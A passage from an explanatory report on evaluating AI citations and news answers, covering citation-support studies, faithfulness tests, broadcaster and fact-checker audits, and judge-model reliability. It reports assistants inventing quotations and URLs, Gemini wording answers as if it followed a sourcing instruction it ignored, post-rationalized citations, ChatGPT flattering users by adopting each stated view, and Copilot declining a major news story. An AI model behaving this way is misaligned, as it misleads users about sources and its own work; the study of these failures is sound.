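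Even a link check can give different results for a person and a program. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to fetch the pages behind 1.27 million citations and succeeded for only 63 percent. About half of the addresses that failed blocked automated visitors or needed a full browser, and another quarter led to PDFs and other files that the program did not read. A person could probably open most of these. Between 2 and 16 percent of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed. One model cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source on climate projections, at a US government address that had gone offline months earlier, so the reader could not check it.

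### Whether more searching helps

Onweller and colleagues tested whether a system that searches more supports its claims better. They varied the maximum number of tool calls (single uses of the search software) from 2 to 150 for two models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
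| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points, which the paper writes as "42%". The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to track which fact came from which page.

That is plausible, but the reports themselves probably changed too. A report based on two searches is likely to make fewer and more obvious claims than one based on 150, and obvious claims are easier to support. A better test would compare support for the same claims at each depth. The figures for GPT-5.4 also look unstable. Over half of its decline came between 2 and 10 calls and another third between 100 and 150, with little change in between. In the main test, where the commercial models made 73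 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent, higher than at any depth above two calls in this experiment.

More material can make an answer more correct even when a smaller share of that material provides direct support. AuthTrace, the test on the works of five Chinese prose writers, scores correctness by comparing each answer with a reference answer. It also measures evidence recall, the share of the required evidence that the system gathered, and evidence precision, the share of the gathered material that directly supports the required evidence or claims. When Wu and colleagues had a simple search system supply 15 passages instead of five, evidence precision fell from 20.8 to 9.9 percent, but evidence recall rose from 67.2 to 76.7 percent and correctness rose from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100.

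In AuthTrace, missing evidence reduced correctness more than irrelevant material did. HippoRAG2 retrieved more irrelevant material than Mem0 but gave more correct answers, because it found 88.3 percent of the required evidence and Mem0 found only 65.4 percent. Across systems and levels of difficulty, correctness correlated strongly with evidence recall (0.96), though this may be partly because harder questions lower both scores.

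Even when the researchers gave the answering model exactly the right passages, it scored only 77.4 for correctness.

These results do not conflict with those on search depth, because AuthTrace does not score citations. A system can find the right passage among 15 and answer correctly, but cite one of the other 14.

### What readers find when they open the source

A score of "supported" or "not supported" does not show how a citation fails. Seo and colleagues used a judge model to place citations on a five-point scale. In March and April 2026, they asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. After removing unreadable pages and unusable text, they had 761,495 citations to score. The examples in the table are invented.

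| Label | Share | Example | What the reader finds on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (5) | 61.2% | The page and the answer both report a 5 percent rise in inspections | The claim |
| Amplified (4) | 7.1% | The page suggests that training may have reduced accidents; the answer states that it did | A weaker or narrower claim |
| Contradicted (3) | 1.1% | The page reports that training did not reduce accidents; the answer states that it did | The opposite |
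| Misattributed (2) | 6.1% | The page reports that another agency's training reduced accidents; the answer credits this agency | Related material about something else |
| Fabricated (1) | 24.5% | The page describes the school's courses; the answer reports a move to the coast | Nothing about the claim |

"Fabricated" means that the main claim is absent from the cited page, even if the claim is true, so the 24.5 percent figure does not measure how often content was invented.

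Each label also means a different amount of work for the reader. A contradiction is alarming but quick to settle, because the page contains the right answer. An amplified claim is easy to miss, because it may match the passage except for a dropped "may" or "in some cases". A misattributed claim is easy to miss too, because the passage uses the same words about something else. An absent claim can take the longest to check, because the reader has to read the whole page to be sure it isn't there, and then still doesn't know whether it is true.

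Seo and colleagues count only the two lowest labels as failures, which gives a failure rate of 30.6 percent. They do so because a reader cannot verify these claims from the cited page, while the page cited for an amplified or contradicted claim at least addresses it. That makes sense for readers who open the page, but for those who don't, a citation to a page that reports the opposite is at least as misleading as one to a page that doesn't address the claim. If everything short of "supported" counts as a failure, the rate is 38.8 percent.

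The judge also looked mainly at the central claim of each cited passage and ignored minor details. A passage rated "supported" may therefore fail the last of the four checks on a citation, which is whether the page bears out every word.

The next table gives the failure rates by system, using the two lowest labels:

| Model | Scored citations per answer | Citations that fail | Answers with at least one failed citation |
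|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 62.9% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 87.8% |
| Sonar | 11.4 | 34.1% | 87.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.8 | 40.5% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.4 | 44.8% | 85.7% |

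The two Claude models fail at almost the same rate per citation, but Sonnet's answers are far more likely to contain a failure because they have more than twice as many citations. Of Sonnet's answers, 63 percent contain a failure, compared with the 83 percent expected if failures were independent. The difference is partly because failures cluster in some answers. The paper's headline figure, that up to 96 percent of answers contain a misleading citation, is higher than any in this table because it also includes sources of an unsuitable type or purpose.

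Differences between companies may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity (which makes Sonar), they took the two sentences before each citation marker, whereas Anthropic and Google mark the text each citation covers themselves. A two-sentence window can include a statement that the citation was not meant to cover, which would make the first three companies look worse.

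Five of these models also appear in *Cited but Not Verified*, and the two studies rank them in nearly the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first of the five in both, and GPT-5 Mini ranks last. But the five models' pass rates are 16 to 28 percentage points lower in Onweller and colleagues' test than in Seo and colleagues'. Haiku's, for example, is 69 percent rather than 88 percent. Lower rates are unsurprising, because Onweller and colleagues scored long research reports and counted every contradiction as a failure. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than any single percentage, at least for models of that generation.

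The strictest standard requires sources to support everything in an answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a framework called SourceCheckup in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. It generates medical questions and checks whether the sources cited in the answers support each statement. According to Seo and colleagues, up to 90 percent of the medical answers it checked lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that working links did not ensure full support, even for models that retrieved documents before answering.

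The 90 percent figure is the share of answers with at least one unsupported statement, so it does not mean that almost nothing in the answers had a source. Answers with ten independent statements would reach that rate if each statement had only a 21 percent chance of lacking support.

### True claims with bad citations, and false claims with good ones

A failed citation does not show that a claim is false. Seo and colleagues describe a question about fish oil and vitamin A on which all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 percent of their citations failed. Because the conclusion was the same, it was either true in every answer or false in every answer, regardless of how many citations failed.

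True claims with bad citations mostly burden the reader, who has to find another source or give up on a correct statement. A strict editor who deletes every unsupported sentence will delete some true ones. The number is hard to estimate because neither Seo and colleagues nor Onweller and colleagues checked the failed claims against other sources.

A false claim is more dangerous when the cited source supports it, because readers who open the link will find the claim more convincing. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the document itself is wrong. Claim 7 in the agency example is such a case, and the old ONS figures for 1973 could produce another.

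The best large-scale evidence on this danger is indirect. Seo and colleagues used expert panels to help rate how suitable each type of source was for each subject. For example, a personal blog gets the lowest score for medicine and law but a good one for cooking. By this standard, 27.1 percent of all citations, and 38.3 percent of those in medicine, law and finance, came from unsuitable sources. About a fifth of all citations had an unsuitable source as their only fault, so a test of support alone would have passed them.

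An unsuitable type of source is only a warning sign, however, because a careful physician's blog may be right and an official page may be out of date. The ratings show where false claims supported by their cited sources are likely to occur, but to count them, researchers would have to check the supported claims against an independent record.

The models that did best on support tended to choose worse sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than GPT-5 on support, but 30.1 percent of its citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 8.0 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 took 42 percent of its citations from official institutions and 5 percent from blogs and social media, while the figures for Haiku were 13 percent and 32 percent.

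Differences between the documents may explain part of this trade-off. A blog post often makes one simple point in plain words, which is easy to repeat accurately, while an official report may be long and heavily qualified. If so, a system could improve its support score by citing simpler and less reliable pages. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats adequacy separately from whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. A source is adequate if features such as its date, study design and study population suit what the user intends to do with the information.

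### Whether the source produced the answer

None of these tests shows whether the cited page influenced the answer. A model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany using only what it learned in training, then attach a document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. A reader can't tell a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one, because the sentence and the link look the same in both cases.

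Some systems attach all their citations this way, writing the answer first and then searching for documents to go with it, so the citations do not show where the answer came from. In other systems, a model reads the documents and writes the citations along with the answer, so the documents may have shaped the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this second type built on Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere designed for answering from documents.

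The researchers gave the model questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages, and collected its answers and their citations. They then took short phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them onto the end of other passages. The phrase alone is not evidence that the emperor penguin is the world's biggest penguin. They then asked the questions again with the altered passages included.

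The right words on a plausible page were often enough for the model to cite it. The model repeated its earlier statement in 63 to 70 percent of cases. When it did, it cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was a random one, 57 percent if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude in their abstract that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, which is more than their experiment shows. The 57 percent is the share of specially altered passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that had no influence on the answer. The test is also clearer evidence of how the model chose its citations than of how it arrived at its answers, because the model could have taken the answer from one passage and then cited another that contained the same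 words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their interpretation would require examining the model's internal states, and that one model is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

Post-rationalization hardly matters to a reader who only wants to verify a claim. If a reliable source states that the agency employed 527 people, the passage is good evidence for that number regardless of when the model found it. Historians and lawyers also look up references for things they already know, and readers don't reject the references for that reason.

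Whether the system used the source it cites matters more to a reader who doesn't open the link and takes it as a sign that the system consulted the source. A system that writes an answer first and then searches for pages that agree with it can find support for many false claims too, because the web contains pages that agree with most of them. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine may be too complex for a reader to check easily, so trust depends partly on how the system used them.

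It also matters to an organisation that changes its documents and expects the answers to change with them. A company may replace its travel policy while its assistant keeps giving the old limits from memory, with links to the new policy. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone alters the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. Their experiment did not test this condition, but an administrator could do so by changing 527 to 540 in a test copy of the agency's report and asking again. If the assistant still answers 527 and cites the altered report, the number did not come from that page.

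## Audits of assistants in public use

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers controlled a model's input and the form of its answer. Auditors give up some of that control to test the products people use. They ask ChatGPT, Gemini or another assistant realistic questions, usually with its default settings, and people who know the subject grade the answers on several criteria.

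An assistant's answers depend on its search software, default settings and content filters as well as its language model. An audit tests all of these together, so it can find faults that a test of the model alone would miss. In June 2025, for example, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Microsoft's Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients in a small town, one of the biggest stories in Norway at the time. Copilot declined to discuss it, possibly because the subject triggered a safety filter.

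Testing an assistant as a whole also makes it hard to find the cause of a fault. If an answer is out of date, the search may have missed the right page, the publisher may have blocked the assistant from reading it, or the model may not have used it. Auditors often don't know which version of a model they tested, because some companies don't disclose it. An audit also covers only a small selection of questions, so its failure rate is not the rate across everything users ask.

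### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest such audits, organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Some broadcasters added their own questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main results cover the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions.

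Journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding value judgements that the cited source does not contain). For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue is one that could materially mislead the user.

Overall, 81 percent of answers had at least one issue, and 45 percent had at least one significant issue. The most common significant issue was sourcing (31 percent), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent). The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

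| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |
| All except Gemini | 34% | 18% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45 to 34 percent, and the share with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31 to 18 percent. The share with a significant accuracy issue hardly changes, because it was between 18 and 22 percent for all four assistants. For the other three assistants combined, significant sourcing issues were therefore no more common than significant accuracy issues.

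Gemini's sourcing had two main faults. In 42 percent of its answers, it gave no link to any specific page. In 54 percent, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 percent of its answers. One Gemini answer claimed to draw on the American broadcaster NPR, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR.

The questions may have encouraged this fault, because each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini's answers were worded as if they followed the instruction when they did not. Few ordinary users are likely to begin a question that way, so they may see the fault less often. Running the same questions without the instruction would have shown how much difference it made.

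The sourcing score also counts more than links that do not support their claims. It includes dead links, unsuitable sources and answers with no links, so a correct answer to "Where is Elon Musk from?" would count towards the 45 percent if it had no link. The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) overstates the result by saying that assistants misrepresent news content 45 percent of the time. A closer figure for misrepresentation is 15 percent, the share with significant inaccuracies among answers that cited a broadcaster's content.

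In the published figures, about 14 percent of answers had a significant issue but no significant sourcing issue. Since 20 percent had a significant accuracy issue, at least 6 percent must have had significant issues with both accuracy and sourcing. These answers are especially hard for readers to correct, because the facts are wrong and the links are of little help.

An answer can also be wrong even when it accurately reports a genuine source. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the errors found in the study, describes Copilot telling the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot had correctly cited a CBC article from 2023, but by 2025 NATO had 32 members, including Sweden. Checking only whether the source supported the answer would not have caught this factual error.

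The context criterion covers omissions, which the four measures miss. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. ChatGPT's answer therefore implies a share of 11 percent instead of 86 percent. Copilot had context problems most often, in 23 percent of its answers, probably because its answers were the shortest.

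Results varied widely by question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", but in only 9 percent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Including more questions like the second would have made the overall rate much lower. The organisers favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not choose questions to trip up the assistants. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks on their websites during the test, so an assistant may not be able to read those pages at other times.

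The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 percent across broadcasters, but these differences are harder to interpret because each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, and some graders may have been stricter than others. EBU and BBC give an example of what they call different "facts" for different users. In Radio-Canada's test, ChatGPT described Trump's trade war as aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while in VRT's test, Perplexity described it as aimed mainly at the European Union. Because the answers came from different assistants, the difference may have nothing to do with the user's country.

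### Invented, altered and misattributed quotations

Quotations are easier to grade than most statements, because a journalist can compare them with the source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had significant issues with the quotation, which is about 126 answers, or 5 percent of all those graded. Gemini produced nearly half of these 126 answers, and its rate was 20 percent of the 290 answers in which it quoted a source. Copilot quoted least often and had the lowest rate, 4 percent.

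Only some of these faults are fabrications. The EBU toolkit lists invented quotations separately from altered ones and from genuine words attributed to the wrong speaker. A Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained both invented quotations and an altered one. It attributed one quotation to the trade union Unite and another to the city council, but the BBC could find neither. It also misquoted Unite's general secretary as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", when she had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts".

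The altered quotation keeps the speaker's meaning, so a check of whether the source supports it might pass it as a paraphrase. It is still wrong as a quotation, because text in quotation marks should be her exact words. In another answer, given to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT quoted a real description of the Ukraine minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but attributed it to President Zelensky instead of his economy minister.

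Some cases fall between invention and alteration. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said that the tariffs were "a very stupid thing to do", and ChatGPT's version probably came from several news reports that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. An editor would have to correct the quotation, but it has some basis in the record.

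### Asking the same questions every day

The EBU and BBC study collected its answers over a few weeks, so it provides little evidence of whether an assistant would give the same answer the next day. To test this, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark in 2026, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People graded the answers.

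Full Fact used five criteria. Factuality covers whether claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly. Transparency covers citing sources and admitting uncertainty. An answer is timely if it uses current information or acknowledges that its information may be out of date. Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility includes balance on democratic questions and not spreading misinformation.

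The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, so someone in Scotland who asks about a benefit could be given rules that are correct only for England. Clear inconsistencies were rarer, although one chatbot stopped answering coherently.

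A factual correctness score would count an outdated answer as false without showing that it had been true a month earlier. The difference matters to developers because better search or fresher data usually fixes outdated information. It also matters to users, who are more likely to be misled about a benefit whose rate changed last week than about one unchanged for years.

Consistency is even harder to see in an average. Suppose one chatbot always answers the same 11 of the 22 questions correctly and the other 11 incorrectly, while a second answers each question correctly on half of the days. Both score 50 percent over the ten weeks. Asking the second chatbot again can reveal a problem, but the first will repeat its mistakes. Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for correctness, as Wang's experiment on company filings also showed.

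A chatbot's answers can be consistent but one-sided. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, gave four of them two opposite statements, one that voter ID laws protect democracy and one that they threaten it. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, ChatGPT changed its view to match each statement, while Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Forum AI failed it for lack of neutrality.

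Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces up to 1,540 answers per chatbot. These answers are good evidence of how stable a chatbot is on those questions, but they cover only 22 topics. A fixed list can also miss errors about breaking events. Full Fact separately reported that Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv, a mistake that no question written in advance would have revealed.

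### Correct answers with bad links

Some audits score the truth of an answer separately from the quality of its sources, and the two scores can differ widely. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a study in which the research group Just Facts asked the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions. Each question was meant to draw out a falsehood popular on the American left or right. One asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as President Trump has claimed. The United States ranked fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020.

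The chatbots' scores ranged from 73 to 94 percent correct when questions targeting right-wing and left-wing falsehoods were scored separately. Overall, 74 of the 400 answers were false, so 81.5 percent were correct. The published percentages fit a split of 33 questions aimed at right-wing falsehoods and 67 aimed at left-wing ones. With that split, Claude got 84 of the 100 questions right, ChatGPT and Gemini 81 each, and Grok 80, a much narrower range than 73 to 94 percent.

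Just Facts also asked for the sources' web addresses and checked all 419 it received. The number of valid sources in the table is the number received minus the faulty ones.

| What the checkers found | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A valid source for the answer | 192 | 46% |
| No such page | 104 | 25% |
| A page that does not answer the question | 77 | 18% |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 18 | 4% |
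| A page that states the opposite | 15 | 4% |
| A page that is itself false | 13 | 3% |

Of the 104 missing pages, 86 appeared in neither Google nor the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. The chatbots probably invented these 86 addresses, about a fifth of all the sources. The other 18 addresses may once have worked. The 13 false pages may still support the answers that cite them. If all 13 did, evidential support would be 49 percent instead of 46.

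ChatGPT had the highest share of valid sources (57 percent) and Grok the lowest (32 percent), although the two had almost the same overall score for correct answers. Claude gave the most correct answers, but only 44 percent of its sources were valid. A chatbot's score for correct answers is therefore a poor guide to whether readers can use its links.

Part of the gap comes from the format of the test. A chatbot can often pick the right answer from two or three options by guessing, but it can't guess a working web address. Just Facts also uploaded the questions in one spreadsheet, which Gemini eventually responded that it could not read. A chatbot given 100 questions at once may not search for each of them. By contrast, nearly all links worked for most models in Onweller and colleagues' controlled test of citations. People who ask one question at a time will probably get fewer dead links than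 Just Facts did.

The correctness scores also depend on the auditor's own judgment, because Just Facts wrote the questions, set the reference answers and graded the results. Many of the questions were already on its website. But it published its plan, questions and documentation, so critics can dispute individual answers. The evidence that the chatbots lean to one side is weaker than the evidence about links, because only ChatGPT's difference between the two sets of questions (94 against 75 percent) was statistically significant.

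Combining several criteria into one failure rate can produce a much higher figure. In May 2026, Forum AI released an audit of more than 3,100 questions on the same four chatbots. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36 percent contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore involved no factual error and came from Forum AI's judgments of balance and of which sources are acceptable. An AI model built by the company graded the answers, with advice from experts, so this audit also lacks the human graders that the EBU and BBC used.

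An audit of health answers in the journal *BMJ Open* rated 49.6 percent of 250 answers as problematic and scored the references separately. It tested models that are now old, with prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The audit is useful for finding weak points, but its result probably exaggerates how often assistants give problematic answers to ordinary health questions.

The distinction between correctness and support matters particularly in law, because a lawyer who copies a bad citation into a court filing will be in trouble even if the rule it is cited for is right. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested AI tools for legal research and graded separately whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. According to the summary in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026), the tools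 hallucinated content more than 17 percent of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering. The products date from 2024, so the figure may not hold for current versions.

### The missing human baseline

None of these failure rates shows whether an assistant is worse than the alternatives. A reader could instead learn about the Myanmar earthquake from a newspaper, a web search or a friend, and all of these can be wrong too. The Decoder's article on the BBC's first audit, *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes.

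The journalists who graded answers in the EBU and BBC study may well have been harsher than outsiders would have been. They knew that the answers came from AI, and often judged how an assistant had treated their own employer's work. Their employers also compete with the assistants for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the journalists knew their own coverage better than outsiders would. But a journalist who dislikes a summary of her own article may rate a small change of emphasis as significant when an outsider would not.

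A fair baseline would require people to answer the same 30 questions within a realistic time limit. Graders would then score their answers and the assistants' without knowing which were which. The result would probably differ by criterion. Many newspaper articles contain no links, so they would fail the sourcing test that Gemini often failed. Professional journalists would probably do much better on quotations, since few of them invent quotations.

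A human baseline matters when someone uses the results to decide whether people should stop using assistants for news. It isn't needed to establish that Perplexity made up two quotations, or that Gemini's sourcing was worse than Copilot's. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations make such errors, but point out that those organisations have procedures for admitting and correcting them. An assistant that gives a wrong answer in a private conversation usually has no way to send the user a correction later.

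Companies also object that audits are too small. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested assistants on money questions, Google replied that the report appeared to rest on just 15 queries. Chance has a large effect in a sample that small. If five of 15 answers were bad, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 58 percent. But 15 queries can still show that a fault exists. Which? found that ChatGPT had linked to a Reddit discussion in an answer about council tax, and that Copilot had offered someone selling a home a paid link to a quick-sale company.

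A large audit can still be unrepresentative. The EBU and BBC graded 2,709 answers, but to only 30 questions. Adding graders or languages would make the result for those questions more precise, but no closer to the rate for the questions that people ask about cooking, tax or medicine. Auditors would need a random sample of real conversations to estimate that rate, and only the companies have those conversations.

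### Whether the assistants are improving

Audits go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their products. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity did not let users see or choose the model. Companies had already released newer models by the time the results appeared in October 2025, so the percentages describe the products as they were in mid-2025.

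A repeated audit can show the direction of change. The BBC tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025:

| BBC answers with a significant issue | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall of 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point change in accuracy could easily be, given the size of the samples. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT's lack of improvement is not surprising, because it ran on GPT-4o in both rounds. Gemini's accuracy issues fell from 46 to 25 percent, but its sourcing issues stayed at about 47 percent.

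The two rounds also differed in ways that could have affected the result. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which if anything should have made the second round look worse. But the organisers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, so it had fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects.

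The difficulty of a news question changes with events, so repeating the same questions does not make audits from different dates comparable. "Who is the Pope?" was an easy question in March 2025 and a difficult one in May, after Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot still named Francis as pope that month, in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Assistants would probably score better on the same question a year later, but only because web pages had been updated. A fairer comparison would match the questions by how recently the facts had changed, and test the old and new versions of an assistant side by side while both were still available.

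## How reliable the measurements are

Most scores in this field come from judge models, because paying people to grade studies as large as Seo and colleagues' would cost far too much. Judge models also make errors, which affect every rate calculated from their verdicts. Researchers measure these errors by comparing a judge's verdicts with labels from people, or by giving the judge answers that contain a known amount of planted error.

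### Agreement with human labels

Simple agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a person and a judge model each accept 80 of 100 claims, and give the same verdict on 84. That sounds good, but if both had picked their 80 claims at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

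Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, used kappa to test how well eight judge models check citations. They started from a long report on 25 subjects and edited about 60 percent of its claims to introduce faults such as wrong dates, reversed cause and effect, and links to the wrong page. For each of the resulting 624 pairs of a claim and its citation, the judges decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The correct labels came from six models and a human reviewer, who checked every label and settled the 378 of 1,248 on which the models disagreed.

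18.4 percent of the citations supported their claims. A judge that rejected every citation would therefore agree with the labels 81.6 percent of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The eight judges had kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 on support and 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance.

Two judges with almost the same kappa can make opposite errors. Figures in the table that begin with "about" are calculated from the published scores.

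| Judge | Kappa on support | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | Support score the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 18% | about 14% | about 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 47% | about 2% | about 12% |

The true score was 18 percent. For the same citations, a researcher who used GPT-5.4-mini would report more than twice as much evidential support as one who used GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's main error was rejecting good citations, which Leung and colleagues conclude is the main problem in judging support overall. GPT-5.4-mini mostly made the opposite error, accepting about 71 bad citations and rejecting about 21 good ones.

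It is less certain which judge is best. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on support, but both had helped to produce the labels. On the 378 disputed decisions, where a person settled the label, GPT-5-mini stayed first on relevance but Opus 4.6 was no longer first on support. The differences on support were within the margin of error, and all the citations came from a single report.

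### Whether judges keep the measures apart

Most of the disputed labels, 263 of 378, were about relevance. The six labelling models disagreed most often when a page was on the right topic but the claim was wrong. For example, the report described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook, which defines it as an infinite sum. The textbook is relevant but does not support the claim, so a model that labels it both irrelevant and unsupportive has confused relevance with support.

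The relevance prompt made this mistake more likely because it asked both whether the page was on the same topic and whether it provided "supporting information for the claims". Leung and colleagues scored relevance and support in separate calls to the model, but separate calls don't prevent the mistake if the wording of one prompt overlaps with the other. A better prompt would state that a page can be relevant even if it contradicts the claim.

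All eight judges also accepted fewer pages as relevant, between 43 and 72 percent compared with 79 percent in the labels. The overlap in the prompt may be one reason. If so, it brings relevance scores closer to support scores than they should be and hides some links that are on topic but don't help the reader. The judges still largely distinguished relevance from support. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, accepted about 72 percent of pages as relevant but only about 26 percent as supporting the claim.

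A judge may also mark a claim as supported because it learned in training that the claim is true, even if the sources don't support it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested this with 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. They removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, so the material could not show whether a claim was true. The models, working alone or in a multi-step procedure, still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, but they did not measure support from the passages.

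### Answers with planted errors

Human labels usually record only whether an answer contains an error, so they can't show whether a judge scores an answer with five errors lower than one with two. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this with 100 questions from Google searches, each with a correct answer of about a paragraph. They had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was a correct paraphrase, and each later version kept the previous errors and added more, until about 80 percent of the selected facts were wrong.

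One answer was about US Independence Day. The second version moved the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the third also changed the year from 1776 to 1781. In the fourth, the federal holiday became "an unofficial event". In the fifth, the colonies gained independence from Spain instead of Britain.

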